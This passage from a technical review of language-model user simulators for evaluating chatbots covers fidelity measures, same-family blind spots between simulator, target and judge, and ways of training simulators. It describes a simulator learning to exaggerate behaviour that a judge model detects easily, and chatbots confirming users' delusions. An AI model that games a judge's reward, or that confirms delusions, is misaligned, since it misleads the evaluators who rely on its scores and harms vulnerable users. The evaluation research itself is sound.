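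Their alternative is to copy real users. GPT-4o extracted short commands, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, from the chat histories of 7,275 users. Each user's profile pairs these commands with quotations from the user's own messages, which show how strongly to follow each command. A GPT-4o judge compared simulated users with the real ones on five aspects of behaviour across 600 conversations. The match rate rose from 24.2% with only a goal in the prompt to 45.3% with a profile.

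One of the five aspects, technical knowledge, matched in 93% of cases with or without a profile. With a profile, the average for the other four rose from about 7% to 33%. That is a large improvement, but two out of three comparisons still failed. It is also unclear what a perfect simulator would score, because a real person writes differently from one day to the next. There may also be some leakage, because in 150 of the conversations the user had no other chats, so the researchers removed all the quotations but kept the commands, which came from the conversation under test.

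The evidence that quotations prevent caricature is indirect. Writing style matched least often in the travel conversations, where many users had lost their quotations, and more often in the business conversations, where fewer users had lost theirs. A direct test would give the simulator the same users' commands with and without quotations.

The profiles also interfered with the tasks. The prompt gave the user's style the highest priority, and one simulator that was supposed to insist on a refund five times instead adopted a hesitant style and agreed to cancel at the first request. Another simulated customer wrote so tersely that the agent cancelled four reservations instead of two. On average, profiles lowered the agent's success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The airline drop is fewer than two of the 50 tasks, and results for individual simulators ranged from a 7.3-point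 gain to a 15.5-point loss. An evaluator who adds real users' styles should check that the simulator still pursues its goal.

These profiles also complicate using activations to measure fidelity. When Jeong and colleagues gave style profiles from Zhu and colleagues' data to Qwen, its activations moved slightly away from the user direction, even though such profiles had made GPT-4o's simulated users more realistic.

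### Do better assistants make worse simulators?

Naous and colleagues base their claim that better assistants make worse simulators on only two pairs of prompted models, which they compared on six measures, including the two role tests described earlier.

GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini on both role tests and at ending the conversation at the right time. It did better on the other three measures: varying its openings, not copying the goal, and sounding human. In the Llama pair, the 8-billion-parameter model was clearly worse than the 1-billion-parameter one on two measures, clearly better on one, and almost level on three. The smaller Llama also came from a later release, so size wasn't the only difference. In their discussion, Naous and colleagues make the weaker claim that stronger assistants "are not necessarily better user simulators", which fits their results better.

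Zhou and colleagues, who have much more data, plotted their simulators' User-Sim Index against ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In most model families, a higher rating didn't reliably go with higher fidelity. The exception was the GPT series, where better assistants tended to be better simulators. Newer results from Sun and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-5-nano, fit this trend. But the trend isn't steep among the recent models in Zhou and colleagues' main results. The five from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 all scored between 71.2 and 73.5, and GPT-4o-mini scored slightly above GPT-4o.

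A single score may hide two opposite effects. A more capable model should be better at keeping track of a complicated goal, but stronger assistant habits could make its messages less like a person's. A simulator can also score well on one part of the index and badly on another. Qwen3-235B had the most human-like communication style of all the simulators in the main results, but one of the lowest scores for reactions to errors. Evaluators therefore can't choose or reject a simulator by its leaderboard position. They need to test each candidate on the behaviour that matters most for their evaluation, and repeat the test when they move to a newer version.

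## Choosing a simulator from a different model family than the target

If two candidate simulators play users equally well and only one is from the target's model family, choosing the other is a sensible precaution, because it should be less likely to make the same mistakes as the target. Researchers have barely tested this in conversations, though, and models from different families still share many errors.

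### How a simulator and a target share a blind spot

A bank might want to know whether its chatbot recognises a customer who is being defrauded. The simulator plays a retired man. A caller posing as the bank's security team has told him to move his savings to a new account as "part of the verification". The simulator, the target and the judge all come from the same model family.

A simulator from the target's own model family may never write the message that the target mishandles. A real fraud victim might ask only "how do i raise my daily limit", and the target would explain how without checking for fraud. But the simulator learned how fraud victims sound from much the same text as the target, so it writes "A man from security told me to move my money and not tell anyone." The target recognizes the fraud and passes every conversation, and running more of them doesn't reveal that it would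 miss the fraud behind the plain request.

A simulator and a target from the same model family can misread the same cue. If both mistake "verification" for a real bank procedure, the simulator plays a calm customer who says the security check is already done, and the target finds nothing wrong. A judge from that family may make the same mistake and record that the target handled a routine transfer correctly.

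Training could link the simulator and the target more directly. If a developer trains a chatbot on conversations in which the developer's own models play the users, a same-family simulator will resemble the users the chatbot was trained on.

### The judge's preference is a separate problem

A judge may also favour text from models in its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for the quality of the answers and found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

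A judge can also be biased against its own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge chose Qwen's feedback 2.78 percentage points less often than other judges did. The comparison with other judges is needed because a judge may choose its own family's answers simply because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no judge scores its own output, which separates a preference for its family from a preference for its own output.

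An evaluator can detect this kind of preference by having a model from another family score the same transcripts. That won't reveal a blind spot shared by the simulator and the target, because the simulator never sent the message that would have exposed it. The two problems overlap when the judge also misreads the cue. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, so what looks like a preference may partly be a shared misunderstanding.

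Coming from a different family doesn't guarantee that a second judge will be good. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges with misleading cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. A second judge from the same family corrected only a fraction of the resulting errors, but which judge from another family did best depended on the cue. Evaluators should therefore choose a second judge for its accuracy on the mistake that matters most in their test.

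### How thin the direct evidence is

A proper test would pair simulators from several model families with targets from the same set of families. The closest published studies cover only some of these pairings.

The steadier results with GPT-4o on both sides, which Seshadri and colleagues tentatively put down to the closer match, rest on three runs with each of four users:

| Model playing the user | Agent's average success rate (%) | Standard deviation over three runs (points) |
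|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 | 3.5 |

A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If results with GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 were equally variable, a difference in spread at least this large would still appear about 23% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. There is also no sign in the averages that GPT-4o was an easier user for an agent running on the same model, since the agent did better with two of the other three simulated users.

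*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with people, comes closer to a full grid of agent and simulator models. It tested GPT-4.1 as the agent with simulators from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families. It also included pairs in which an agent and its simulator were the same model. The simulated user's participation helped the agent with every simulator, but by varying amounts. The paper concludes that using GPT-4.1 as the default simulator didn't inflate the main results. However, a benefit with every simulator doesn't establish this, because GPT-4.1 could still have inflated the size of the benefit. The comparison also used only 60 tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and a moderate family effect would be hard to detect.

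*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) studied auditors, models that question a target to draw out bad behaviour. It paired two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, with two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Only one of the four pairs, Grok questioning itself, shares a family, so anything unusual about its results could be a quirk of that pair rather than an effect of the shared family. The researchers estimated how information helps an auditor separately for each pair, which is a sensible precaution when mixing families.

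Larger comparisons vary only the simulator. Zhou and colleagues tested 31 simulators but used only one agent for the main results, and all five agents that Phan and colleagues tested were versions of one agent.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) crossed simulators in a different way. The researchers trained one copy of a small Qwen agent with gpt-oss-20b as the user and another with gpt-oss-120b, then tested both copies with both users. Partway through training, each copy outscored the other with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 points in one case and 8.8 in the other. This advantage looks like the practice effect described above, but the researchers are right not to treat it as real, because each copy was trained only once and scores on the 34 test tasks varied by 2.9 to 9.5 points between rounds of testing.

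*SimRec* (2026) trained a shopping recommender using the same model to play the customer. On one dataset, this nearly matched training with a separate simulator (34.72 against 35.42 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality), but on another it scored much lower (19.77 against 24.72). The simulators also differed in capability and stability, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gap came from using one model for both roles.

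### Errors that different families share

Using a simulator from a different family can remove only errors that differ between families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the company effect was only 2.2 points.

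More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike* likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as capability increased. Two leading models from rival companies may therefore share more errors than their separate origins suggest, although both studies used fixed questions rather than conversations.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured shared error in models that stand in for survey respondents. Zerhoudi had six models from four families (GPT, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) answer 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries, then compared their answers with real survey results.

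For one answer to one question, let $e_{s,c}$ be the error of simulator $s$ for country $c$, meaning the simulated percentage minus the real one. The error has three parts:

$$e_{s,c} = a + p_c + m_{s,c}$$

Here all the simulators share $a$, which is the same in every country, and $p_c$, which varies between countries. The term $m_{s,c}$ is each simulator's own deviation, which averages to zero across the simulators. The two shared parts made up 58% of the error variance, and about two thirds of that shared error was the same in every country.

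Disagreement between the simulators can't reveal shared error. With $K$ simulators, disagreement is the average distance of each estimate from the group's mean. The shared parts move every estimate and the mean by the same amount, so only the simulators' own deviations remain:

$$D_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_s |m_{s,c}|$$

For example, three simulators might estimate that 58%, 60% and 62% of people agree with a statement. Their mean is 60%, and they differ from it by about 1.3 points on average. That disagreement is the same whether the real figure is 60% and the mean is exactly right, or the real figure is 40% and the mean is 20 points too high.

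Running the same simulator again doesn't help either, because it reduces only random variation. In a related analysis, Gemma 4 31B gave the most consistent answers of the six and had the largest error, while Mistral Small varied the most and had the smallest error. Consistent results, like those Seshadri and colleagues saw when GPT-4o played both sides, are therefore not evidence of accuracy.

Disagreement was still somewhat useful for identifying invalid estimates, which Zerhoudi defined as those with an error clearly more than ten points. The test used AUC, the probability that an invalid estimate shows more disagreement than a valid one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.71 for single percentages and 0.87 for differences between two countries. It was higher for differences because the error $a$ cancels when one country's figure is subtracted from another's.

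With one model per family, the score for differences was 0.88, almost the same as with all six models, so the extra GPT and Mistral models added little. The study couldn't test whether mixing families helps, because that would require comparing four models from four families with four from a single family, and no family had more than two.

If a very patient simulator raises the success rates of two targets by ten points each, the difference between them is still correct. But a family effect favours only the target from the simulator's own model family, so it distorts the comparison.

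Zerhoudi's main results concern single survey answers, so the 58% can't be applied to dialogues, where errors can build up over many turns. In an exploratory test on conversations about giving to charity, all the simulators overstated how engaged people were, and they did so too uniformly for Zerhoudi to test whether disagreement could predict the errors.

The pattern is similar in customer service. With the three leading commercial models that played users in Phan and colleagues' study, the agent's measured success rates were within two points of each other, and all were at least 18 points too high.

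Chen tested a change of family in the study of the matchmaking service, using DeepSeek V4 Flash instead of Claude as the simulated customer in 200 conversations. On the five-step scale of interest, DeepSeek's messages were 0.43 steps too keen for people who didn't buy and 0.10 too keen for those who did. Claude's figures were 0.40 and 0.09, so switching families made almost no difference to the simulator's failure to disengage. Both simulators continued conversations that real customers had had with the same sales agent. The result shows that the two families share an error, but it doesn't show how either behaves with a target from its own family.

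Chen also tried a judge from a different family on 150 conversations with Claude as the simulator. With a DeepSeek judge, the measured bias was 0.56 steps for non-buyers and 0.20 for buyers, larger than with the Claude judge. The Claude judge may have missed some of the excess interest in messages that Claude wrote, but the increase could also come from the different sample.

Repeating a result with a second model family is still worthwhile. *Controllable User Simulation* compared several simulator designs using Gemini models, then repeated the comparison with Qwen3. With Gemini, the variance of the accumulated error after five turns was 5.14 for the simplest design and 0.05 for the paper's own design. With Qwen3, the figures were 3.81 and 0.11, so the advantage isn't limited to Gemini.

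### A two-by-two test for a family effect

An evaluator can test for a family effect with two model families. In this invented example, simulators from families A and B each talk to targets from both families, with the same personas and the same judge. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the judge found a failure.

| | Target A (%) | Target B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 4 | 9 |
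| Simulator B | 8 | 5 |

With simulator A alone, target A looks safer. With simulator B alone, target B does. The family gap $G$ is the average for the cross-family pairs minus the average for the same-family pairs. In each $r$, the first letter is the simulator and the second is the target:

$$G = \frac{r_{AB} + r_{BA}}{2} - \frac{r_{AA} + r_{BB}}{2} = \frac{9 + 8}{2} - \frac{4 + 5}{2} = 4 \text{ points}$$

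Each simulator and each target appears once in each average, so a harsher simulator B or a weaker target B would shift both averages equally and leave the difference between them unchanged.

A gap of 4 points between rates this low needs a lot of conversations. With $n$ independent conversations per pair and the rates written as fractions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(G) = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\sum r(1-r)}{n}}$$

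where the sum runs over the four pairs. With 100 conversations per pair it is about 2.5 points. The 95% interval then runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points, so there may be no family effect at all. The evaluator needs about 300 per pair, or 1,200 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points.

Even 300 conversations may be too few if they come from 30 personas used ten times each, because conversations with the same persona tend to go the same way. If the correlation between them were 0.1, the 300 would be equivalent to only about 158 independent conversations. Using the same personas with all four pairs recovers some of that loss. It also lets the evaluator calculate the gap for each persona and check that one or two personas don't account for all of it.

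Discarding conversations could create a gap in measured failure rates even if the simulator and target share no blind spot. For example, if both targets really fail in 8% of conversations, but the simulator in same-family pairs breaks character after half of the failures, discarding those conversations lowers the measured same-family rate to about 4%.

The judge can also widen the gap if it is lenient only when the simulator and target both come from its own family. Leniency towards target A that is the same with both simulators largely cancels out. A judge from a third family is safer, and human reviewers should check a sample of conversations from each simulator-target pair.

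Even a large, clean gap might have a cause other than model family. For example, simulator A might write long messages that confuse target B, while simulator B uses slang that confuses target A. With only two families, the results would look the same as those from a shared blind spot. Four families would give 16 pairs, four of them same-family, and a gap that appeared across all four families would be much harder to attribute to quirks of particular models.

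A simulator from a different model family might find more failures because it writes strange messages that no real user would send, so the higher failure rate isn't necessarily the more accurate one. Someone has to read the failures and judge whether a real user could have caused them.

### When one remedy undoes another

Evaluators can't always use a simulator from a different family than the target. Aquilina and colleagues chose a Qwen simulator for their delusion study because closed models broke character, but one of their six targets, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was also a Qwen model. The judge was another version of that model.

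The researchers acknowledged that the judge might favour a model from its own family. They repeated the analysis with a different judge and reached the same main conclusions. Changing the judge doesn't address the overlap between simulator and target, because the new judge scored conversations with the same simulated users.

The overlap clearly didn't make the Qwen target look safe. It confirmed the delusion in more than half of its replies to delusional users, about as often as two other small models. In the final phase, it directed the user to help in 37% of conversations with users who were only distressed, but in only 11% of those with delusional users. It might have done even worse with another simulator, which would affect its rank among the weaker models. The comparison between distressed and delusional users is less affected by the overlap, because the Qwen target faced the same simulator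 in both cases and any constant advantage cancels.

Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the personas, is also from the same family as one of the targets, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku was one of the two safest targets, confirming delusions in under 5% of its replies. GPT-5.5 did about as well and is from a different family, so the shared family probably doesn't explain Haiku's result.

A judge is easier to replace than a simulator, because far fewer models can convincingly play a delusional user for 16 turns than can act as a judge. *Audit tools of the trade* first used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but the model often refused. Switching to a panel of GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3 solved the refusals, and none of the three shared a family with the auditors or targets.

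For vulnerable personas, evaluators should prioritize faithful role-play over using a simulator from a different family. A simulator that refuses or softens the role can spoil the whole test, while the size of any family effect is still unknown. If the best simulator shares a family with one target, evaluators can check for an effect by rerunning that target and one unrelated target with the next-best simulator from another family. In the delusion study, each target had 180 conversations with basic instructions, so this check would take 360 more. If only the Qwen target's results got worse with the new simulator, its original rank would be in doubt, and the evaluator should report both sets of results.

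## Training a model to play users

If no available model from any family plays the user well enough, an evaluator can train one on real users' messages. Such models lose some of the assistant habits that remain after prompting and steering, but they have other faults. Showing that they are more realistic is also harder than it looks.

### How UserLM-8b learns the user's side

Naous and colleagues built UserLM-8b, which did well on the role tests described earlier, in five steps:

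1. They collected real conversations from WildChat, a public set of 478,498 English chats between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336. One prompt template alone had appeared in 81,196 chats.
2. GPT-4o read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted, for example to get recommendations of places to see in Algeria. The summary deliberately leaves out details. Without any stated intent, an evaluator can't steer the simulator towards a task, and with a complete one the simulator just repeats it.
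3. The model received the intent and the conversation so far, and learned to predict the person's next message. The assistant's replies served only as context.
4. After the assistant's last reply, the model learned to produce a special marker that ends the conversation.
5. The training started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, not the assistant version. It took 227 hours on four graphics cards.

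In the notation of the first section, with the intent as $c$, a conversation with $K$ user messages gives $K+1$ predictions. Training maximises

$$\log u(x_1 \mid c) + \sum_{t=1}^{K} \log u(x_{t+1} \mid c, H_t, y_t)$$

where $x_{K+1}$ is the end marker. Every prediction here follows a real person's earlier messages. In a test, the simulator has to continue from its own, so one odd message can lead to another, and this kind of training never corrects that.

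Starting from the base model instead of the assistant model affected the simulator's behaviour as well as its prediction error. The 8-billion-parameter simulator scored 80.2 for how human its opening messages sounded when trained from the base model, and 56.5 when trained from the assistant model. The version trained from the assistant model was slightly better at keeping the user's role (95.5% against 94.0%) and sticking to its original request (97.8% against 94.7%).

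The researchers gave each simulator real conversations and checked whether it stopped where the person had. They report an F1 score, which is high only if the simulator stops at most of the real endings and rarely stops at the wrong time. UserLM-8b scored 63.5, the older USP-8b 21.3, GPT-4o-mini 15.3, and GPT-4o, which almost never ended a conversation, 1.4. There is no human score for comparison, and 100 isn't a realistic target because two people reading the same chat would often disagree about whether the user was finished. The score also doesn't separate users who left satisfied from users who gave up, and prompted simulators miss the users who gave up.

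UserLM-8b's naturalness score of 80.2 is close to the 90.2 for real users. But Naous and colleagues point out that AI detectors mostly detect the style of assistants. A high score therefore shows that UserLM-8b doesn't write like an assistant, but not necessarily that it writes like a person.

### Is a harder user a more realistic one?

Naous and colleagues then tested GPT-4o as an assistant with two simulated users, UserLM-8b and GPT-4o itself. The 65 tasks were a mix of maths word problems and short Python programs, with ten conversations per task. The assistant succeeded if any of its attempts was correct. It scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. The researchers conclude that more realistic conditions expose weaknesses in the assistant.

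No people did these tasks, though, so we don't know if the true figure is nearer 57% or 75%. A user who typed nonsense would have lowered the score even further. The results for each type of task give some reason for doubt:

| Tasks | Measure | GPT-4o as user (%) | UserLM-8b as user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Parts of the problem revealed | 97.1 | 76.5 |
| Maths | Assistant's success | 85 | 46 |
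| Code | Parts of the problem revealed | 79.1 | 76.6 |
| Code | Assistant's success | 70 | 63 |

Every part of these maths problems is needed for the answer, but UserLM-8b left out almost a quarter of the parts, so the assistant sometimes lacked the information to solve the problem. On the coding tasks, where the two simulated users revealed about the same amount, the assistant's score fell by only seven points. The published averages imply that maths made up roughly a third of the tasks but accounted for about 70% of the overall fall.

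The rules of the experiment may explain some of the missing information. The researchers discarded any message from UserLM-8b longer than 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem. They also prevented it from ending the conversation, starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here", or repeating itself word for word. Someone with a maths problem might well paste all of it into the chat, but the 25-word limit prevents UserLM-8b from doing so. The naturalness test used openings of at least 50 tokens, or very roughly 38 words, so most of the messages in this experiment would have been too short for that test.

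The paper describes these restrictions only for UserLM-8b. Running GPT-4o as the user under the same 25-word limit would show how much of the 17-point fall came from the limit and how much from the training.

UserLM-8b also added requirements of its own in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Real users do this too, but the automatic scoring is based only on the original task. In one of the published examples, the simulated user asks for the function to be named "rabbit". If the hidden tests use a different name, an assistant that does what the user asked could fail.

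The fall in scores may still be in the right direction. In customer service, agents did worse with people than with most prompted simulators, so a somewhat harder user is plausible. But a lower score alone isn't evidence of realism, because missing facts and invented requirements also lower it.

### The same model as a customer

Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8b as a customer on τ-bench, where it scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. Of the 12 general-purpose models in their main results, only Claude 3 Haiku scored lower, at 61.8. UserLM-8b sometimes opened with "Hi, I'm a customer service agent", even though it had stayed in the user's role in 94% of the earlier tests.

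The agent also succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and the three other specialised models than with people. These four were not among the best simulators, so a harder user is not always a more realistic one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the models' limited ability to follow instructions for complex role-play.

That explanation fits how UserLM-8b was trained. It learned from short summaries that left out the details, while playing a τ-bench customer requires keeping track of a name, a ZIP code, order numbers and a list of preferences. UserLM-8b used 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of its turns, compared with 1.0% for people. Zhou and colleagues compare the result to someone reciting facts.

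Its score for reactions to errors was much better, at 80.0, the third highest among the 16 simulators in the main results. Its communication style scored only 30.8, even though training on real messages ought to improve style. People chatting with ChatGPT may write differently from people trying to change a flight, in which case the simulator learned the wrong style for this test.

Long conversations are another likely problem. UserLM-8b was trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 words, including the assistant's replies. A long customer-service conversation can exceed that, and a 16-turn conversation about a delusion almost certainly would.

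### Rewarding consistency

Training a model to predict the next message teaches it to imitate people one turn at a time. Reinforcement learning has the model hold conversations, scores them and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so it can target faults that only appear over several turns.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to reduce persona drift in simulators playing a patient, a student and a chat partner. The rewards measured whether each message fit the persona, whether it fit the simulator's earlier messages, and whether the simulator gave stable answers to questions about itself. Training cut inconsistency by more than 55%.

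Training for consistency should help when a simulator stops acting like the nervous first-year student it was told to play. But a consistent user isn't necessarily realistic. People contradict themselves, especially when they are upset, and a patient who starts out hopeless may feel differently after a good conversation. A simulator could also play a severely depressed person as mildly sad throughout, and the measure that compares its messages with one another would not detect the error.

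### Teaching difficult behaviour

With MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues instead train their simulator to be difficult. They want it to be able to show 13 behaviours, including self-contradiction, which a consistency reward penalises.

They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to predict human messages in 21.2 million examples from 62 datasets. That is about 20 times as many examples as UserLM-8b was trained on.

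The second stage uses ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which users also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. A chat log doesn't contain this information, so someone who types "ok thanks" may be satisfied or may have decided that the chatbot is useless. MIMESIS learned to write a private thought before each message, and the agent receives only the message.

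On a benchmark called Mistakes, the original 9-billion-parameter model scored 60.7% and typically wrote 540 words of reasoning before its answer. Training on human messages alone cut the reasoning to 56 words and the score to 25.7%. Reinforcement learning without ThoughtTrace raised the score to only 36.0%. With ThoughtTrace, the score reached 63.0% and the long reasoning returned. So the reported thoughts helped mostly by repairing damage from the first stage of training.

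In the third stage, GPT-5.6 searched the ThoughtTrace conversations for uncooperative behaviour and merged its findings into 13 types. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others included adding requirements after the assistant had made progress, refusing to answer a clarifying question, insisting on something policy forbids, and dropping a request before it was resolved.

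The simulator then practised these behaviours in customer-support scenarios, alongside 23 other simulation tasks. Each practice conversation assigned one behaviour, except for a third of them, in which the user was neutral. GPT-5.5 scored each conversation on whether the behaviour appeared ($e$), whether it came at a sensible point ($p$), how natural the user sounded ($n$) and how well the user kept to the facts of the scenario ($c$). The reward was

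$$r = \frac{2.0\,e + 1.5\,p + 1.0\,n + 0.5\,c}{5.0}$$

and the simulator got only half of it if it described the behaviour instead of acting it out. This was a real problem at first. In 41% of its early practice conversations, the larger model wrote things like "as a frustrated customer, I will now...", but this largely disappeared within the first 50 of 500 training steps.

Adding the difficult behaviours raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on a shortened User-Sim Index from 73.9 to 80.2. The model still cooperated in the neutral scenarios, where it scored at least 0.98 out of 1, so it had not just learned to be difficult with everyone.

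### How a reward can teach caricature

The weights in that formula favour obvious behaviour. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the task is to play an impatient customer, a simulator that shows impatience at the right moment but sounds completely unnatural and contradicts the scenario gets 3.5 out of 5, or 0.7. One that is perfectly natural and accurate but never seems impatient gets 0.3. The simulator also learns to show whatever the judge, GPT-5.5, detects as impatience, and exaggerated impatience is easier to detect.

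The training scores don't show the simulator becoming less natural, on average, as it learned to show the behaviour. Naturalness rose by 0.07 to 0.10, while the scores for showing the behaviour rose by 0.32 and 0.44 for the two models. But the simulator was trained to raise the same judge's scores, so they are not an independent measure of naturalness.

The private customer with the desk lamp, who refused to identify himself until he asked for a transfer, suggests that exaggeration still happens. The larger MIMESIS model's private thoughts show how it develops. The thoughts before the first and second messages both included a reminder to be reluctant to share information, and the model was still generating plans around its boundaries at a point where the real person had already given his details. Reading a sample of these thoughts is an easy way to check whether a simulator is exaggerating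 one trait at the expense of the rest of the persona.

An evaluator also has to decide how often each behaviour should occur. GPT-5.6 found 862 instances of these behaviours in 2,155 conversations, so at most 40% of the conversations contained any, compared with two thirds of the practice scenarios. A test with the same mix as the training would probably contain far too many difficult users.

### Which agent produced the 63.6%?

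Phan and colleagues report a success rate on τ-bench of 63.6% when people play the users and between 82.4% and 84.4% when three frontier models do. The rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure with every simulator trained to play users, and at least 14.9 points away with every off-the-shelf model.

Phan and colleagues describe the agent as GPT-5.5 throughout, but Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6% for people with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The rest of the human data also matches after rounding. In both papers, groups of people compared with one another have the same scores: 87.4 for communication style, 97.9 for information pattern, 88.0 for clarification and 93.5 for reactions to errors, with a calibration error of 0.081. Phan and colleagues very likely reused the earlier human results, although their paper doesn't say that the agent was different.

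If so, the comparison changes both the user and the agent. GPT-5.5 may well be better at these tasks. If it would succeed 73% of the time with real people, the frontier models would make the tasks about 10 points too easy, not 19, and a trained simulator that produced exactly 63.6% would make them nearly 10 points too hard.

This makes the claim that trained simulators match human difficulty uncertain, but it doesn't affect the broader finding that prompted models are too easy. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for both people and simulators and still found a gap of up to 14 points.

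The mismatch would also affect the User-Sim Index, because one of its components compares success rates. In the shortened version, which leaves out the survey, MIMESIS-9B scored 80.2 and GPT-5.5 as the user scored 76.7. Averaging only the four behavioural scores gives 76.9 and 75.6, which more than halves the lead, and puts OSim-8B, another trained simulator, ahead of both at 78.9. MIMESIS-9B's remaining lead over GPT-5.5 comes mostly from reactions to errors, where it scored 92.5 against 82.8. Its communication style was no closer to people's than GPT-5.5's was (51.8 against 55.2).

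To settle this, someone would have to put a few dozen people in front of the GPT-5.5 agent with the same tasks.

### Testing simulators by the assistants they train

One way to judge a simulator without deciding which of its behaviours matter is to train an assistant with it and then ask people whether the assistant improved. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, published in May 2026 by Suh, Raj and colleagues, describes such an experiment.

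The researchers trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, with reinforcement learning, varying only the user simulator. For some copies, the simulator was a larger Qwen model instructed to role-play a user. For one, it was the same larger model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages. Then 283 people chatted with the assistants and chose between them two at a time.

| Comparison | Preferred the first assistant (%) |
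|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the untrained assistant | 50.6 ± 4.2 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1 ± 3.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the role-playing one | 57.3 ± 3.8 |

Training with the role-playing simulator did not improve the assistant in any way people could detect. The assistant's scores with that simulator rose only because it had learned to please a kind of user who doesn't exist. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest gain, but one clearly larger than chance would explain. This gain is some of the best evidence for training simulators on human messages, because it rests on which assistant people preferred rather than on how closely the simulator resembled them.

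The researchers also ran cheaper comparisons on WildBench, a set of difficult tasks from real users. The assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one 68.4% of the time. An assistant that had practised with the simplest role-playing simulator won 55.4% of the time, and giving that simulator random personas, such as an impatient user, raised the win rate to 61.3%. Better prompts therefore closed about half of the gap between the simplest simulator and the fine-tuned one.

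Using a larger model as the role-player barely raised the win rate, from 60.0% at 14 billion parameters to 63.3% at 32 billion. The same increase in size raised the fine-tuned simulator's win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. WildBench comes from the same source as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may give that simulator an advantage here. This objection applies less to the study with people.

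The benefit was largest in creative writing, role-play and editing, and there was no significant difference in maths or coding. This makes sense if the simulator mostly teaches the assistant how to deal with people, but it also means the result provides little evidence about narrow tasks with one right answer.

This experiment shows that training simulators on human messages makes them more useful for improving assistants, but it doesn't show that the scores they produce are accurate. For example, a simulator that is twice as impatient as real customers might teach an assistant to be concise and still give a misleading success rate.

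Phan and colleagues did a similar experiment with MIMESIS. An agent trained with it averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for one trained with GPT-5.5. The MIMESIS-trained agent did better with all nine simulators used for testing, none of which it had trained with. But all nine were language models, so the result doesn't show that people would notice the improvement.

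### Base models, and two models in tandem

A base model is an attractive starting point because nobody has trained it to be agreeable or to refuse. Results from Naous and colleagues support starting with one to make the simulator sound natural and end conversations. But a base model isn't essential, since the fine-tuned simulator that helped assistants improve with real people began as an assistant model.

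A base model with no further training continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the evaluator has to supply the beginning of a transcript, and the model may not carry on in the same voice. On real ChatGPT conversations, the base models without further training predicted users' messages worse than the assistant versions did.

When "pretrained" Qwen models played customers in the MIMESIS paper, the agent's success rate was about 15 points lower than with people. This result doesn't settle the question either, because one of those models wrote hundreds of words of reasoning before answering on Mistakes, which suggests that it had been through post-training and wasn't a raw base model.

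The two kinds of model have complementary weaknesses, so an evaluator could combine them. An assistant model would keep track of the goal and choose what the user should get across next, such as "the agent has opened the wrong order". A base model or a user language model would then phrase it as a person might, perhaps "no thats not it", without having to remember a page of instructions.

This arrangement wouldn't remove assistant bias from the decisions. If the planner decides that the customer should calmly accept a refund to the wrong card, the writer will produce a very natural message accepting it. The planner could soften a suicidal user in the same way, and the writer might then leave out the one detail that mattered. The evaluator would have to save the plan for every turn and compare it with both the persona and the final message. MIMESIS does something similar with a single model,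 which writes a thought before each message, so its thoughts can be checked the same way.

### What fine-tuning costs

Training a model to play users takes little compute. UserLM-8b took less than ten days to train on four graphics cards and is free to download. Finding the right conversations to train on is much harder.

WildChat contains conversations with people who chose to use it, on topics they chose. Its first release, which most of this work relies on, covers April 2023 to May 2024 and two older OpenAI models, and users may treat newer assistants differently. In addition, 91% of WildChat conversations have five or fewer user turns, so the data contains little of the slow escalation that a long safety test tries to reproduce.

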